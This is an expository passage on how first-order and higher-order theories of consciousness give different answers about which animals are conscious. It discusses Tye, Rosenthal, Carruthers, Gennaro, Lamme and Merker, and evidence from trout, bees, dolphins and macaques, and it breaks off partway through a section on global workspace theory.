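# How Theories of Consciousness Change the Answer to Which Animals Are Conscious

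## What does it mean to ask which animals are conscious?

Research on animal consciousness asks which animals other than humans have experiences, and what those experiences are like. The first question is called the Distribution Question, a name taken from an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Animal Consciousness*. For much of the twentieth century, researchers who studied animal behaviour tended to avoid both questions. Interest revived after about 2000, as the science of human consciousness grew, and philosophers, neuroscientists and comparative psychologists now work on them together.

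Part of the answer has wide support. In 2024 more than 500 scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They agreed that there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has objected that the declaration exaggerates the support even for mammals and birds.

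The signatories made only the weaker claim for the group that includes fish. A rainbow trout has working nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to tissue damage, and an optic tectum, a layered midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes. In several species of teleosts, the large group of bony fish that includes trout, the tectum combines sight, hearing and touch into a map of the surroundings centred on the fish's own body, according to *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* (2015). Trout injected with an irritant breathe faster, eat less and take less notice of new objects in the tank, and morphine eases these effects.

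Suppose two theorists accept every item on this list. One follows the philosopher Michael Tye, who holds that a sensory state is conscious when it is ready to directly affect beliefs and desires. Tye thinks honey bees are conscious because they learn from what they sense and adjust their behaviour to it. Trout learn too, so by the same reasoning they are conscious. The other theorist thinks a state is conscious only when its subject has a thought about being in it. Nothing on the list suggests that a trout thinks about its own seeing or its own sore lip, so this theorist concludes that it probably feels nothing. More facts of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what consciousness requires.

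Most researchers who write about fish are unsure whether fish feel pain. The neuroscientist Brian Key published an article denying that they do, and *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) reports that 83% of the 43 responses to Key's article took no firm stance on the question.

### Experience, wakefulness and self-awareness

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and on some of them it is easy to say whether a trout is conscious. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in that state, a phrase that comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. Tasting coffee and having a toothache are phenomenally conscious states, but the nervous system's tracking of blood sugar presumably is not. Many researchers on animals consider this sense the most important for both ethics and science, and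 it is usually what they mean when they write "consciousness" without an adjective.

Being awake is different from being conscious in the sense of feeling something. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2025) points out in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* that insects alternate between sleep and waking, and respond to their senses when awake. Hardly anyone thinks this settles whether insects feel anything.

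Perceiving something is also different from experiencing it. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess whether the blind region contains an X or an O, their guesses are remarkably accurate, and they can reach for objects there with roughly 80% or more of normal accuracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. A patient known as D.F., with damage in a different part of the visual system, cannot say which way a slot is turned but angles her hand almost normally when she posts a letter through it. Because human vision can guide these responses without reported experience, a fish swerving around a rock is weak evidence that the fish experiences the rock.

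The philosopher Ned Block introduced a separate term, access consciousness, for when a representation is available for reasoning and the rational control of action. We can conceive of access without experience, but access could still be evidence of experience, just as a fever is evidence of influenza even though the two are different things.

Self-awareness is a further question, and it has simple and elaborate forms. An animal that keeps track of how its own movements change its sensations has a simple form, which is probably very widespread. Awareness of oneself as someone with a life story may be uniquely human. An animal might well feel pain without thinking of itself as having a past, so the inability to think this way is poor evidence that it feels nothing. Awareness of one's own mental states is harder to separate from consciousness, because under some theories a version of it is necessary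 for any experience.

Creature consciousness is a property of a whole animal, while state consciousness is a property of one of its mental states. If a mouse stays in its hole because it perceives a cat outside, it is a conscious creature in the sense that it is conscious of the cat. Whether its perception of the cat is a conscious state is a separate question, since blindsight shows that perception can be unconscious. The Distribution Question is about animals, but answering it depends on their mental states, because a species counts as conscious if its members have at least some conscious states, however many of their other states are unconscious.

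Asking which animals are conscious assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer for each animal, and not everyone accepts this. Peter Carruthers, among others, argues that we get our concept of consciousness by attending to our own experiences and thinking "that sort of state". If that concept picks out a loose family of properties rather than one natural kind, there may be no fact of the matter about whether an animal with only some of those properties is conscious. Most of the debate assumes that there is one. It doesn't also need to assume a single scale on which some species are more conscious than others, and researchers seem very unlikely ever to agree on such a scale.

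### First-order and higher-order theories

The two conclusions about the trout come from two families of theory. Both rely on the idea of a mental representation, a state of mind that is about something, as a perception of a tree is about the tree. Most of an animal's representations, if it has any, are about its surroundings or its body, and philosophers call these first-order. A higher-order representation is about another of the subject's own mental states.

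On a first-order theory, a state can be conscious without the subject representing that state. Whether it is conscious depends on its content and what it does. Tye's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes, requires the content to be "poised", or available to shape beliefs and desires directly. A feeling of hunger is poised because it leads at once to a desire to eat. Representations formed too early in processing a signal are not poised, so on Tye's view they have no felt character.

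On a higher-order theory, a state is conscious only if the subject represents or monitors it. In the best-known version, the higher-order thought theory that Rosenthal has developed over several decades, the subject monitors a state by having a thought that she is in it. This thought need not be conscious, and usually it is not. If it had to be, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. On this theory, then, a trout's seeing could be conscious if the trout had an unconscious thought that it was seeing. The trout would not have to introspect, in the sense of turning its attention on its own mind, but even the unconscious thought is a demanding requirement for a trout.

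Both first-order and higher-order theories have to explain absent-minded driving, an example from the philosopher David Armstrong (1968). A driver deep in conversation "comes to" after several miles with no sense of having seen the road. She must have seen it, or she would have crashed. A first-order theorist can say that her perceptions guided her hands and feet but weren't available for belief and deliberate thought. A higher-order theorist can say that she didn't represent her own seeing. The example illustrates both views but is a weak test of them, since she may have experienced the road dimly and forgotten it at once. Rosenthal, himself a higher-order theorist, classes such driving as inattentive, not unconscious. He bases the case for unconscious perception on laboratory work such as masking, in which one image, shown very close in time to another, keeps people from consciously seeing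 it.

The transitivity principle, which sounds close to a truism, draws people to higher-order theories. It holds that whenever a mental state is conscious, its subject is in some way aware of being in it. A state that its subject is in no way aware of being in is therefore not conscious. For example, it is hard to make sense of a raging toothache that the sufferer is not aware of at all.

The philosopher William Lycan used this principle to argue for a higher-order theory. A conscious state is one whose subject is aware of it. To be aware of something is to have a mental state directed at it, and a state can be directed at a thing only by representing it. So a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Lycan later did so himself, in a 2014 paper with Wesley Sauret, which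 held that attention can make us aware of our mental states without representing them. If that is right, whether the transitivity principle leads to a higher-order theory depends mostly on what it means to be "in some way" aware of a state, and a person can accept the principle while rejecting the theory.

First-order theorists have also responded to the problem of blindsight in other ways. Some attribute the patients' guesses to something more like unconscious beliefs than genuine perceptions. Others accept that the perceptions are real and unconscious, and explain the lack of experience by saying that the perceptions are available for movement but not for belief and thought. A few, including Block in 1995, have argued that blindsight involves experience to which the patient has no access. This last view creates a problem for the study of animals, because it separates experience from the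 reports that researchers rely on even in people.

### From a theory to a species

A theory of consciousness specifies a capacity that makes an animal conscious. Evidence from anatomy or behaviour then suggests whether a species has that capacity, and so whether it is conscious. In higher-order thought theory, the capacity is having thoughts about one's own mental states. The evidence suggests that trout have no such thoughts, so under this theory they would have no conscious states.

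To conclude that an animal is not conscious because it lacks some capacity, we must show that the capacity is necessary for consciousness. Concluding that an animal is conscious because it has the capacity requires showing that the capacity is sufficient. This is harder to establish from research on humans, because the human brain may also supply something else that consciousness requires and that nobody has identified.

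The theory may be wrong. Rosenthal defends the inference anyway, following Daniel Dennett's rule that we should first build the best theory of consciousness in humans and then look at which animals have the features it describes. His main reason is that behaviour shows what a mental state represents but not whether the state is conscious, so behaviour alone cannot tell us which animals are conscious. Critics answer that no theory has enough support to be used this way, and the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo have counted 22 theories. Rosenthal replies that most of the 22 are fringe views and that a lack of consensus does not refute any of them. His reply is fair, but even the few serious theories give opposite answers about whether the trout is conscious.

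Many researchers prefer to work from markers, meaning behaviours or brain features that raise the probability of consciousness without proving it. Similarly, people could identify gold by its shine and softness long before they knew its atomic structure. But the choice of markers still depends on theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animal consciousness acknowledges that researchers with different theoretical sympathies choose different markers. Those who favour a global workspace, a mechanism that makes a selected representation available to many mental processes at once, look for working memory and attention. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, doubt that such functional markers are relevant.

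A sound theory can still lead to a wrong answer about which animals are conscious if someone misdescribes the capacity it refers to. Tye counts flexible learning guided by inner representations as a sign of belief, so he counts bees as conscious. Allen-Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, replies that blindsight patients learn too. Their performance improves with practice, and a word shown in the blind region can affect how they interpret an ambiguous word they hear, as when "river" or "money" influences how they understand "bank". If this kind of learning amounts to belief, then blindsight involves belief without experience, and Tye's condition is too weak. Otherwise, bees may not have beliefs either. Allen-Hermanson concludes that bees are probably not conscious on a first-order theory, and that the same may be true of fish. He and Tye work within the same family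 of theories and largely agree on what bees can do, but they disagree about what counts as "first-order thought".

"Higher-order representation" is just as open to different readings. Allen-Hermanson finds it highly implausible that animals other than mammals have higher-order abilities, and infers that fish, amphibians, lizards and insects are not conscious according to higher-order theories. This inference is persuasive if higher-order representation requires thoughts about one's own mind. It is much less persuasive if a simple mechanism that checks the quality of a sensory signal is enough, because a brain might have that mechanism without being capable of such thoughts.

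Evidence about the animals themselves can also mislead. Even closely related species can behave similarly through different mechanisms, so an animal can appear to have a capacity that it lacks. It is at least as easy to overlook a capacity that an animal has, because a lack of test results can be mistaken for evidence that the capacity is absent. There are more than 32,000 species of fish, for example, but most of what is known about them comes from teleosts, and for many capacities researchers have run suitable tests on at most a few species.

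In *Theories of consciousness*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Birch (2022) challenged the conventional wisdom that consciousness is likely to extend to many more animals on a first-order theory than on a higher-order one. He gave two reasons for thinking that the distinction between the two families has become less clear. First, Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith had argued that a global workspace cannot work effectively without a form of metacognition, the representation or evaluation of one's own mental states or processes. Second, Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory is a higher-order theory, but it does not require the brain to copy sensory content into a second state, only to tag that content with a time and mark it as reliable. Birch suggested that this kind of monitoring could turn out to be more widespread among animals than global broadcasting is.

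## Why have first-order theories been thought to admit more animals?

Behind the conventional wisdom that Birch challenged is an argument with five premises:

1. On a first-order theory, an animal is conscious if it has perceptions of the right kind, available to guide what it believes and does.
2. Many animals have such perceptions.
3. On a higher-order theory, an animal is conscious only if it has thoughts about its own mental states.
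4. Having such thoughts requires concepts of mental states, such as the concept of seeing or of being in pain.
5. Few animals have these concepts.

If all five are true, many animals are conscious on a first-order theory and few on a higher-order one. In this argument, a concept is a component of thought. An animal without the concept of a tree may see trees, but it can't think that something is a tree. Likewise, an animal without the concept of seeing can't think that it is seeing.

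First-order theorists disagree about how many animals have the right kind of perceptions. Tye includes bees, for instance, but Allen-Hermanson does not. Even a strict first-order theory, however, does not require an animal to think about its own mind, so the argument that first-order theories admit more animals depends mostly on its assumptions about higher-order theories.

### Carruthers's version

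Peter Carruthers accepted the conclusion about animals that many other higher-order theorists have tried to avoid. He developed his theory in the book *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000). In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, he then asked what the theory implies for animals and how much the answer matters.

On Rosenthal's theory, a perception is conscious when its subject actually has a thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories illustrates a problem with this, using the view over a city from a high window. A person seems to be conscious of trees, roads, buildings and moving cars all at once. If each detail needs its own thought, the brain has to produce a huge number of thoughts with no apparent purpose. Carruthers avoided the problem by making the theory dispositional. On his version, a perception is conscious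 if it is available to a faculty of higher-order thought, which can form beliefs about the perception but doesn't have to.

Carruthers draws on consumer semantics to explain how mere availability could make a perception feel like something. On this family of views, what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. Research on prosthetic vision suggests how this might work. Blind people wore a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they felt only tickling, but after controlling the camera themselves for a while, they began to experience objects at a distance, such as a ball coming towards them. The input was the same, and only the brain's use of it had changed. Carruthers thought that something similar happens when a perception of green is available to a faculty that understands what experiences are. On his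 view, the perception then represents both green and *seeming* green, and the second content gives it a subjective feel.

The dispositional theory is hardly less demanding for animals than Rosenthal's, even though it doesn't require a higher-order thought to occur. An animal's perceptions must be available to a faculty that can think about experiences as experiences, so the animal must have that faculty. Rosenthal objects that a mere disposition to have a thought doesn't make anyone aware of anything. One possible reply uses Dennett's example that people know wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if they have never thought about it.

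One of Carruthers's main arguments against first-order theories starts from the hypothesis that the brain has two visual systems. The dorsal system guides movements as they happen and holds information for only about two seconds. The ventral system supports planning, thought and lasting memory. In humans, only the outputs of the ventral system are conscious. A first-order theorist can point out that only these outputs are available for belief and planning. But both systems represent the world, and Carruthers saw no reason why this availability should give the ventral outputs a subjective feel. Availability to higher-order thought would explain the feel. However, this explanation depends on consumer semantics, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a state's content depends only on what causes it.

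All mammals, at least, seem to have both systems. The outputs of a monkey's ventral system probably feed its beliefs, desires and plans much as a human's do, and reach almost as many other parts of its mind. Carruthers thought the only relevant difference might be that humans have a faculty of higher-order thought and monkeys don't. A first-order theorist who accepted this description of the monkey would have good reason to call it conscious.

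Carruthers's evidence that few animals can have higher-order thoughts came mainly from chimpanzees. Rocco Gennaro's *Consciousness* (2018) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees begged for food as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from a person who could see, which suggests that they had no concept of seeing. Researchers were still arguing about such results when Carruthers wrote. He reasoned that if chimpanzees can't have higher-order thoughts, probably no animals except humans can. A first-order account might extend consciousness to insects, as Tye had argued in 1997, and Carruthers agreed that insects perceive things and have beliefs. He said he had "no axe to grind" and would accept that chimpanzees or dolphins were conscious if they turned out to have higher-order thoughts.

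The bucket experiment tests whether chimpanzees understand other minds, but on Carruthers's theory, consciousness depends on whether they can think about their own. He linked the two by claiming that our ancestors evolved a faculty for working out what others were thinking, so as to predict and manipulate them, and that people apply it to themselves only as a by-product. If it had evolved for monitoring one's own reasoning, people should be good at noticing and correcting their mistakes in reasoning, but without training they are remarkably bad at it. They also misread their own minds. In one experiment, experimenters showed the word "Walk!" to only the right half of a split-brain patient's brain. The patient got up and, when asked why, said that he wanted a drink from the fridge. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not received the instruction, so he made up a reason without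 realising it.

If Carruthers is wrong about how the faculty evolved, an animal's failure to understand other minds is weak evidence that it isn't conscious. Other theorists disagree with him. Alvin Goldman holds that the ability to attribute mental states to oneself comes before the ability to attribute them to others, and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that the two abilities are independent. On either view, an animal could fail to understand other minds and still be aware of its own perceptions.

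Carruthers thought that denying consciousness to most animals would change little in psychology. Robert Lurz had argued that we explain people's behaviour by their conscious experiences and should explain the same behaviour in animals in the same way. Carruthers replied that a person picking out a ripe tomato and a monkey picking out a ripe fruit both choose it because they see that it is red and take redness as a sign of ripeness. The person's perception is also conscious, but in his view this plays no part in explaining the choice. His reply assumes that a person without the capacity for higher-order thought would have chosen the same tomato, and he admitted that there is no evidence for this independent of his theory. He also thought that the question matters little for how we should treat animals. He has since given up higher-order theory for a first-order view.

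### Do other animals have concepts of mental states?

Some experiments suggest that animals understand more about other minds than the chimpanzees with the bucket seemed to. Rhesus monkeys competing with a person for grapes chose a silent container over a noisy one, but only when silence would help them get the grapes unnoticed. Scrub jays that have hidden food in front of another bird often come back alone and hide it somewhere else. In *HOTT and heavy* (2024), Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos argue that many animals have the higher-order thoughts that consciousness requires. As Rosenthal notes, part of their case is that some animals represent others of their species as perceiving things. Chimpanzees, for example, seem to know what other chimpanzees can and can't see.

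It is hard to show that any of these animals is thinking about a mental state. A chimpanzee with a simple concept of seeing, which concerns only where someone's eyes are pointing, could think that a banana is in a rival's line of sight without thinking about the rival's mind. Similarly, the monkeys may have known only that noise makes people turn round. Higher-order thought theory requires a richer concept, of seeing as a mental state, and it is less plausible that most species have it.

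Gennaro relies more on evidence about how animals represent themselves. He uses the term "I-thoughts" for thoughts about oneself or one's own mental states, and argues that they can be much simpler than critics suppose. Scrub jays store crickets, which they prefer but which soon rot, and nuts, which last longer. Days later they remember what they stored, where and when. Gennaro infers that the birds have memories of episodes in their own past, and so some concept of themselves. He acknowledges that this interpretation is controversial. A simpler interpretation is that a jay keeps track of how old each store of food is without representing itself as the one who remembers hiding it.

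The best-known evidence comes from tests of uncertainty. In one, a dolphin learned to press one paddle if a tone matched a sample and another if it didn't. Experimenters then made the tones very hard to tell apart and added an "escape" paddle, which earned less than a correct answer but more than a wrong one. The dolphin used it in much the same pattern as humans and rhesus monkeys do. Gennaro concludes that the dolphin knew that it didn't know the answer.

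Carruthers explains the same behaviour without supposing that the dolphin has thoughts about its own thoughts. Beliefs come in degrees, and a strong belief is just one that the animal is more likely to act on. On a hard trial, the dolphin believes about equally strongly that the tones match and that they don't. It wants the reward and wants to avoid a mistake, so it is drawn to both answers and becomes anxious. All it needs is a rule for getting out of this state, such as "take the third option if there is one". To apply the rule, the dolphin must detect the state, but it can do that from its anxiety or from its own behaviour, such as moving its head from side to side. It doesn't need to think of the state as uncertainty. People in the same situation say they chose the third option because they knew they were unsure. Carruthers suggests that this is often an interpretation they add to a decision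 they reached in the same way as the dolphin.

Gennaro replies that explanations like this can be more complicated than the one they replace. If humans and dolphins respond in the same way, it may be simpler to give both the same explanation than to invent a separate first-order one for the dolphin. This would be a good reply if Carruthers explained the two species' decisions differently, but he gives the same first-order explanation for both and adds only that humans then interpret what they did.

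Even if animals monitor their own uncertainty, they might do it without concepts. Rosenthal argues that great apes and some monkeys monitor and control their own cognitive processes, and that this requires them to represent those processes. He argues that higher-order thoughts are less demanding than such monitoring and control because they don't involve evaluating anything. Berger and Mylopoulos defend the same theory but are more cautious on this point. They note that an animal's brain might assess whether a state is accurate without using any concept of a mental state, or at a level below the animal's own thinking. If so, the dolphin experiments could support a higher-order theory that requires only a simple monitor, but not the theory that Gennaro, Rosenthal, Berger and Mylopoulos all defend.

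Gennaro has also tried to make the concepts themselves simpler. In 1996 he suggested that an animal without the concept of experience could still think "this is different from that", where "this" is its experience of red and "that" its experience of green. It is hard to explain why such a thought is about the experiences rather than the red and green things. In his 2012 book *The Consciousness Paradox*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued instead that because animals have the right kind of higher-order thoughts, they must have the concepts those thoughts contain. That inference is valid, but it won't persuade a critic who doubts that animals have the thoughts because she doubts that they have the concepts.

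Gennaro estimates that many mammals and birds have higher-order thoughts, and that insects and crustaceans are less likely to. He thinks some behaviour of bees and fish might justify attributing self-awareness to them. He concedes that higher-order thought theory may exclude more animals than some other theories do. So even on his generous reading of the evidence, the conventional view that first-order theories admit more animals could be right, although the gap would be much smaller than Carruthers supposed.

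### How sophisticated does a higher-order thought have to be?

Critics often say that higher-order theories over-intellectualise experience by making something as simple as seeing red depend on elaborate thinking. Richard Brown, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019), reply that the critics have misunderstood what higher-order theorists mean by "thought", "introspection" and "self". Philosophers usually write a higher-order thought as a sentence, such as "I see red", which suggests someone deliberately examining her own mind. The thought the theory requires is automatic, and its "I" need not involve a rich idea of who one is.

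In response to the worry about concepts, some higher-order theorists say that the necessary concepts are innate, some that having them takes little sophistication, and others that no concepts are needed. Higher-order thoughts might also use comparisons, such as "x is bluer than y", which would reduce the number of separate thoughts needed for a rich scene.

Brown and colleagues show that the thoughts required by higher-order theories could be simpler than critics assume, but they don't show that these thoughts are simple enough for most animals. In their comparison of theories, they still list higher-order thought theory as requiring both complex thoughts and conceptual processing. They conclude only that it is an open question whether animals are conscious on a higher-order theory. They suggest that perhaps only humans are aware of themselves as the owners of their experiences, and that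 other animals, especially primates, may have higher-order awareness of what they perceive or remember without this sense of ownership. Other animals might have more primitive forms of awareness, such as awareness of the state of the body, with no higher-order representation, but it is hard to see how these could be conscious on a higher-order theory.

Rosenthal goes further and argues that very many animals must have higher-order thoughts, because they have to learn which sensations go together. A human infant, for example, has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Rosenthal says that to learn this, the infant must represent the two sensations as going together. Vision can't represent the link, since it doesn't represent sounds, and hearing can't represent it either. Rosenthal infers that only a thought can, and since the thought is about sensations,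 it is a higher-order thought.

If this is right, higher-order thought theory might admit nearly as many animals as a first-order theory. But the infant could learn instead that the face and the voice belong to the same person, which is a fact about the world and not about its sensations. Rosenthal answers that the infant has no access to faces and voices except through its sensations. That is true, but the infant can use a sensation to learn about something without representing the sensation, just as a person can read a thermometer without thinking about her eyesight. Rosenthal also considers the objection that the infant merely learns a statistical association, and replies that it will represent many of these associations in thought, as when it hears its mother and expects to see her. Expecting to see her may be a higher-order thought, but expecting her to appear is not, and the infant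 would behave the same way in both cases.

The argument covers only sensations and perceptions. Rosenthal thinks people become aware of their own thoughts through language. A child learns that when it is inclined to say something, it can describe itself as thinking that thing, and with practice this step becomes automatic. Animals and infants that can't speak can't take this step, so their thoughts are never conscious, even if their pains and perceptions are. Berger and Mylopoulos don't commit themselves to this conclusion, and would welcome a version of the theory that attributed conscious thoughts to some animals.

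### Testing for conscious sight in monkeys

Rosenthal developed these views in reply to Dennett, who had doubted that animals without language could have thoughts about their own mental states. Dennett also doubted that experiments could reveal consciousness in animals. An animal can learn to press a button when it sees something, but the press might be a trained response to a state that isn't conscious. Rosenthal proposes testing for unconscious perception instead. If a perception fails a good test for being unconscious, we can conclude that it is conscious.

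His main example is a 1995 experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig on three macaques. Surgeons had removed the primary visual cortex on the left side of the monkeys' brains, which left them with blindsight in the right half of the visual field. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant "nothing appeared". When a stimulus fell in the blind half of the field, they touched this spot whenever it was available. When it wasn't, they often touched the right place, so their brains must have registered the stimulus. They never gave the "nothing" response to a stimulus in the intact half, and Rosenthal concludes that they saw these stimuli consciously.

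Carruthers had already discussed similar work by the same researchers and drawn no such conclusion. He pointed out that a monkey that gives the "nothing" response is indicating that no light is there, not that it is unaware of one. If macaques had no higher-order thoughts, Rosenthal's theory would imply that they see everything unconsciously. A strong signal from the intact half of the visual field would still lead them to judge that something was there, and a weak signal from the blind half might not, in which case they would behave exactly as Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys did. Rosenthal has reason to take this possibility seriously, because he says that unconscious perceptions usually carry weaker signals than conscious ones. The experiment shows that macaques lose something when they lose this part of the brain, and the analogy with human patients makes it reasonable to suspect that they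 lose conscious sight. But the experiment doesn't test whether they have the thoughts that Rosenthal's theory requires.

The same doubt applies to Helen, a rhesus monkey whose primary visual cortex was removed in the 1960s. After adjusting, she could avoid obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. The one known human patient with such complete blindsight can avoid obstacles, but not fluently. Rosenthal considers whether Helen recovered so well because her sight had never been conscious. He rejects this possibility because of Cowey and Stoerig's results, so he can be no more confident about Helen than he is in that experiment.

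Rosenthal also suggests using change blindness, the failure to notice an obvious change in a scene. It occurs in animals as different as chimpanzees and pigeons, and humans often register the changes unconsciously. An animal might indicate that it had seen no change while its other behaviour showed that it had registered one. Experimenters could then compare these trials with trials on which it indicated that it had seen the change. Such a study could extend the search for unconscious perception well beyond primates, but its results would be open to the same first-order interpretation.

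### Turning the argument against higher-order theories

Many philosophers, including Fred Dretske, Tye and William Seager, have reversed the argument. It seems obvious to them that dogs, cats and human babies have experiences, so they conclude that if higher-order theories imply otherwise, those theories are false. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) describes Carruthers as accepting the implication and others as denying that the theories have it.

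Carruthers tried to explain away the intuition. When we wonder what a bat's perceptions are like, we imagine them from the inside, and whatever we imagine that way is a conscious experience of our own. We don't know how to imagine an unconscious perception, so we come to believe that the bat's perceptions are conscious. If the belief comes from this, it is poor evidence against a theory that denies it. But the explanation doesn't show that the belief is false, and some people hold it for other reasons, such as the similarities between human and animal brains.

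The implication is harder to accept when the subjects are human. Carruthers noted that if his theory was correct, and if autism involved an inability to have higher-order thoughts, then an autistic person might choose fruit by its colour without consciously experiencing the colour. He added that any such claim would need qualifying because autism varies so much. Many autistic people describe what they see and hear in great detail, which is a strong reason to reject at least one of the two assumptions.

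Those who deny the implication have to weaken the requirement without making it trivial. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that an animal might represent its own states only implicitly, through how those states interact and control its behaviour. But then almost any creature would qualify, because an animal that drinks when thirsty implicitly represents its thirst in this sense just by drinking.

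Birch has raised a related difficulty, the "dilemma of demandingness", for anyone who applies a theory of human consciousness to other species. Berger and Mylopoulos summarise it as saying that theories based on the human case can't be used to assess animals, and vice versa. They answer that higher-order thought theory escapes the dilemma because people arrive at it from the transitivity principle, which ties consciousness to awareness of one's own states and applies to a bat as much as to a person. That may be so, but the theory also requires this awareness to be a thought, which makes it harder for animals to qualify as conscious.

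A separate argument for excluding animals relies on anatomy. Some higher-order theorists locate the higher-order states in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Many animals have no prefrontal cortex, so if consciousness requires one, they aren't conscious. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because people with extensive prefrontal damage still have experiences. Gennaro thinks other areas of the human brain can support higher-order thoughts. Paul and colleagues also point out that a different structure might do the same job in a distantly related species. If it can, the absence of a prefrontal cortex doesn't by itself show that an animal isn't conscious.

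The argument from concepts applies only to theories on which the higher-order state must contain concepts of mental states. It makes consciousness hard to attribute to most animals on Carruthers's, Rosenthal's and Gennaro's theories, unless these concepts turn out to be simpler or more common than the evidence so far shows. It doesn't directly apply to inner-sense theory, the view that the brain perceives its own perceptions much as it perceives the outside world, because perceiving something doesn't require a concept of it. But inner-sense theory could still exclude most animals. Carruthers argued that an inner sense would have to be almost as complex as vision, and that it would most plausibly have evolved to help its owner understand and manipulate others. If so, we should expect to find it only in animals with demanding social lives.

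That objection is weaker if the monitor does not have to reproduce everything it monitors. On perceptual reality monitoring theory, as Brown and colleagues classify it, the higher-order state is only an index of the sensory signal, and consciousness does not require complex thoughts or concepts.

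## How far do first-order theories disagree about animals?

First-order theories agree only that an animal can be conscious without representing its own mental states. They disagree about what else a conscious state requires, and some of their requirements are much harder for an animal to meet than others. The argument behind the conventional wisdom groups these theories together, despite their differences, as theories on which many animals are conscious.

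### Tye, Lamme and Merker

Tye's theory is called PANIC because it requires content that is poised, abstract, nonconceptual and intentional. Content is intentional if it represents something. It is abstract because no particular object has to be part of it, so a hallucinated dagger can look the same as a real one. It is nonconceptual because people can sense more than they have concepts for, such as fine differences between shades of red. The content must also be poised to affect beliefs and desires, so an animal needs beliefs and desires as well as senses, but it doesn't need concepts of all the colours and smells it senses.

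Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls Tye's PANIC theory a relative of global workspace theory, and Carruthers (2017), in *The problem of animal consciousness*, groups Tye with the workspace theorists Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene. The two theories could still disagree about a bee, because its perceptions might be available to a few simple beliefs and desires without reaching the wide range of systems that a global workspace supplies.

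In his 2016 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, Tye argued for consciousness in animals without relying on PANIC. He used a principle he called Newton's rule, that the same effects have the same causes. If people and crabs react in the same way to the same harmful stimulus, and pain causes the reaction in people, we may infer that pain causes it in crabs too, unless we have a specific reason not to. Birch objects that everything depends on what counts as such a reason. People often learn to avoid things because they hurt. But a rat's spinal cord can learn avoidance after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain, and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, can learn it too. According to Jonathan Simon's review of Carruthers's 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers objects that before using the rule, we have to know which human behaviour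 conscious perception causes, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory explains experience without referring to beliefs or desires. When light reaches the eye, signals first pass forward through the visual areas in a "feedforward sweep", which can activate even high-level areas without any experience. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and on Lamme's theory this local feedback produces the experience. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) explain in *Conscious birds* that the theory distinguishes two stages. Feedback within the sensory areas is enough for "seeing". If it extends to the prefrontal areas, the subject also has "knowing", which makes the experience available to memory and report.

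An animal would need feedback connections in its sensory pathways that carry signals during perception, but it wouldn't need to be able to report anything. Birds have these connections in their visual system and in areas further on. Maldarelli and Güntürkün think that birds probably meet the theory's requirements, but that this remains unproven until someone tests the role of feedback directly, for example by using light to switch the relevant neurons on and off. How many other animals qualify depends on how closely their circuits have to resemble the mammalian visual cortex. Feedback between neurons is common in nervous systems, so a loose reading of the theory could include a great many species, while a strict one might exclude every animal without something like a cortex.

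The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, so his theory doesn't require a cortex. He gives a large role to the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the trout's optic tectum. The colliculus combines information from several senses and helps turn the animal towards objects around it. All vertebrates have a version of this structure, so the theory plausibly implies that they are all conscious, including trout. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended the theory to insects. They argued that the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, does the same job, because it also uses several senses to model the moving animal in its surroundings and guides what the animal does next.

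Merker's evidence comes largely from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise people, and responded with apparent emotion to family members. As Birch explains, critics point out that these children have some cortex left, which might explain their behaviour. They also point to people with blindsight, who have an intact midbrain but report seeing nothing. If those reports are right, a working midbrain isn't enough for conscious sight.

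Barron and Klein added evidence from people recovering from anaesthesia. Midbrain structures became active early in these people, but parts of the cortex became active too. The anaesthesia researchers also counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, which unconscious people can sometimes do. So the theory that counts the most animals as conscious has weak support from human evidence, which is one side of Birch's dilemma of demandingness.

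### How a global workspace works

Global workspace theory has much better evidence from humans. Baars set it out in 1988, and Dehaene and his colleagues later developed it into a theory about networks of neurons. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel. One might process colour and another the direction of a sound. These systems are fast and reliable, but each shares its results with only a few others.

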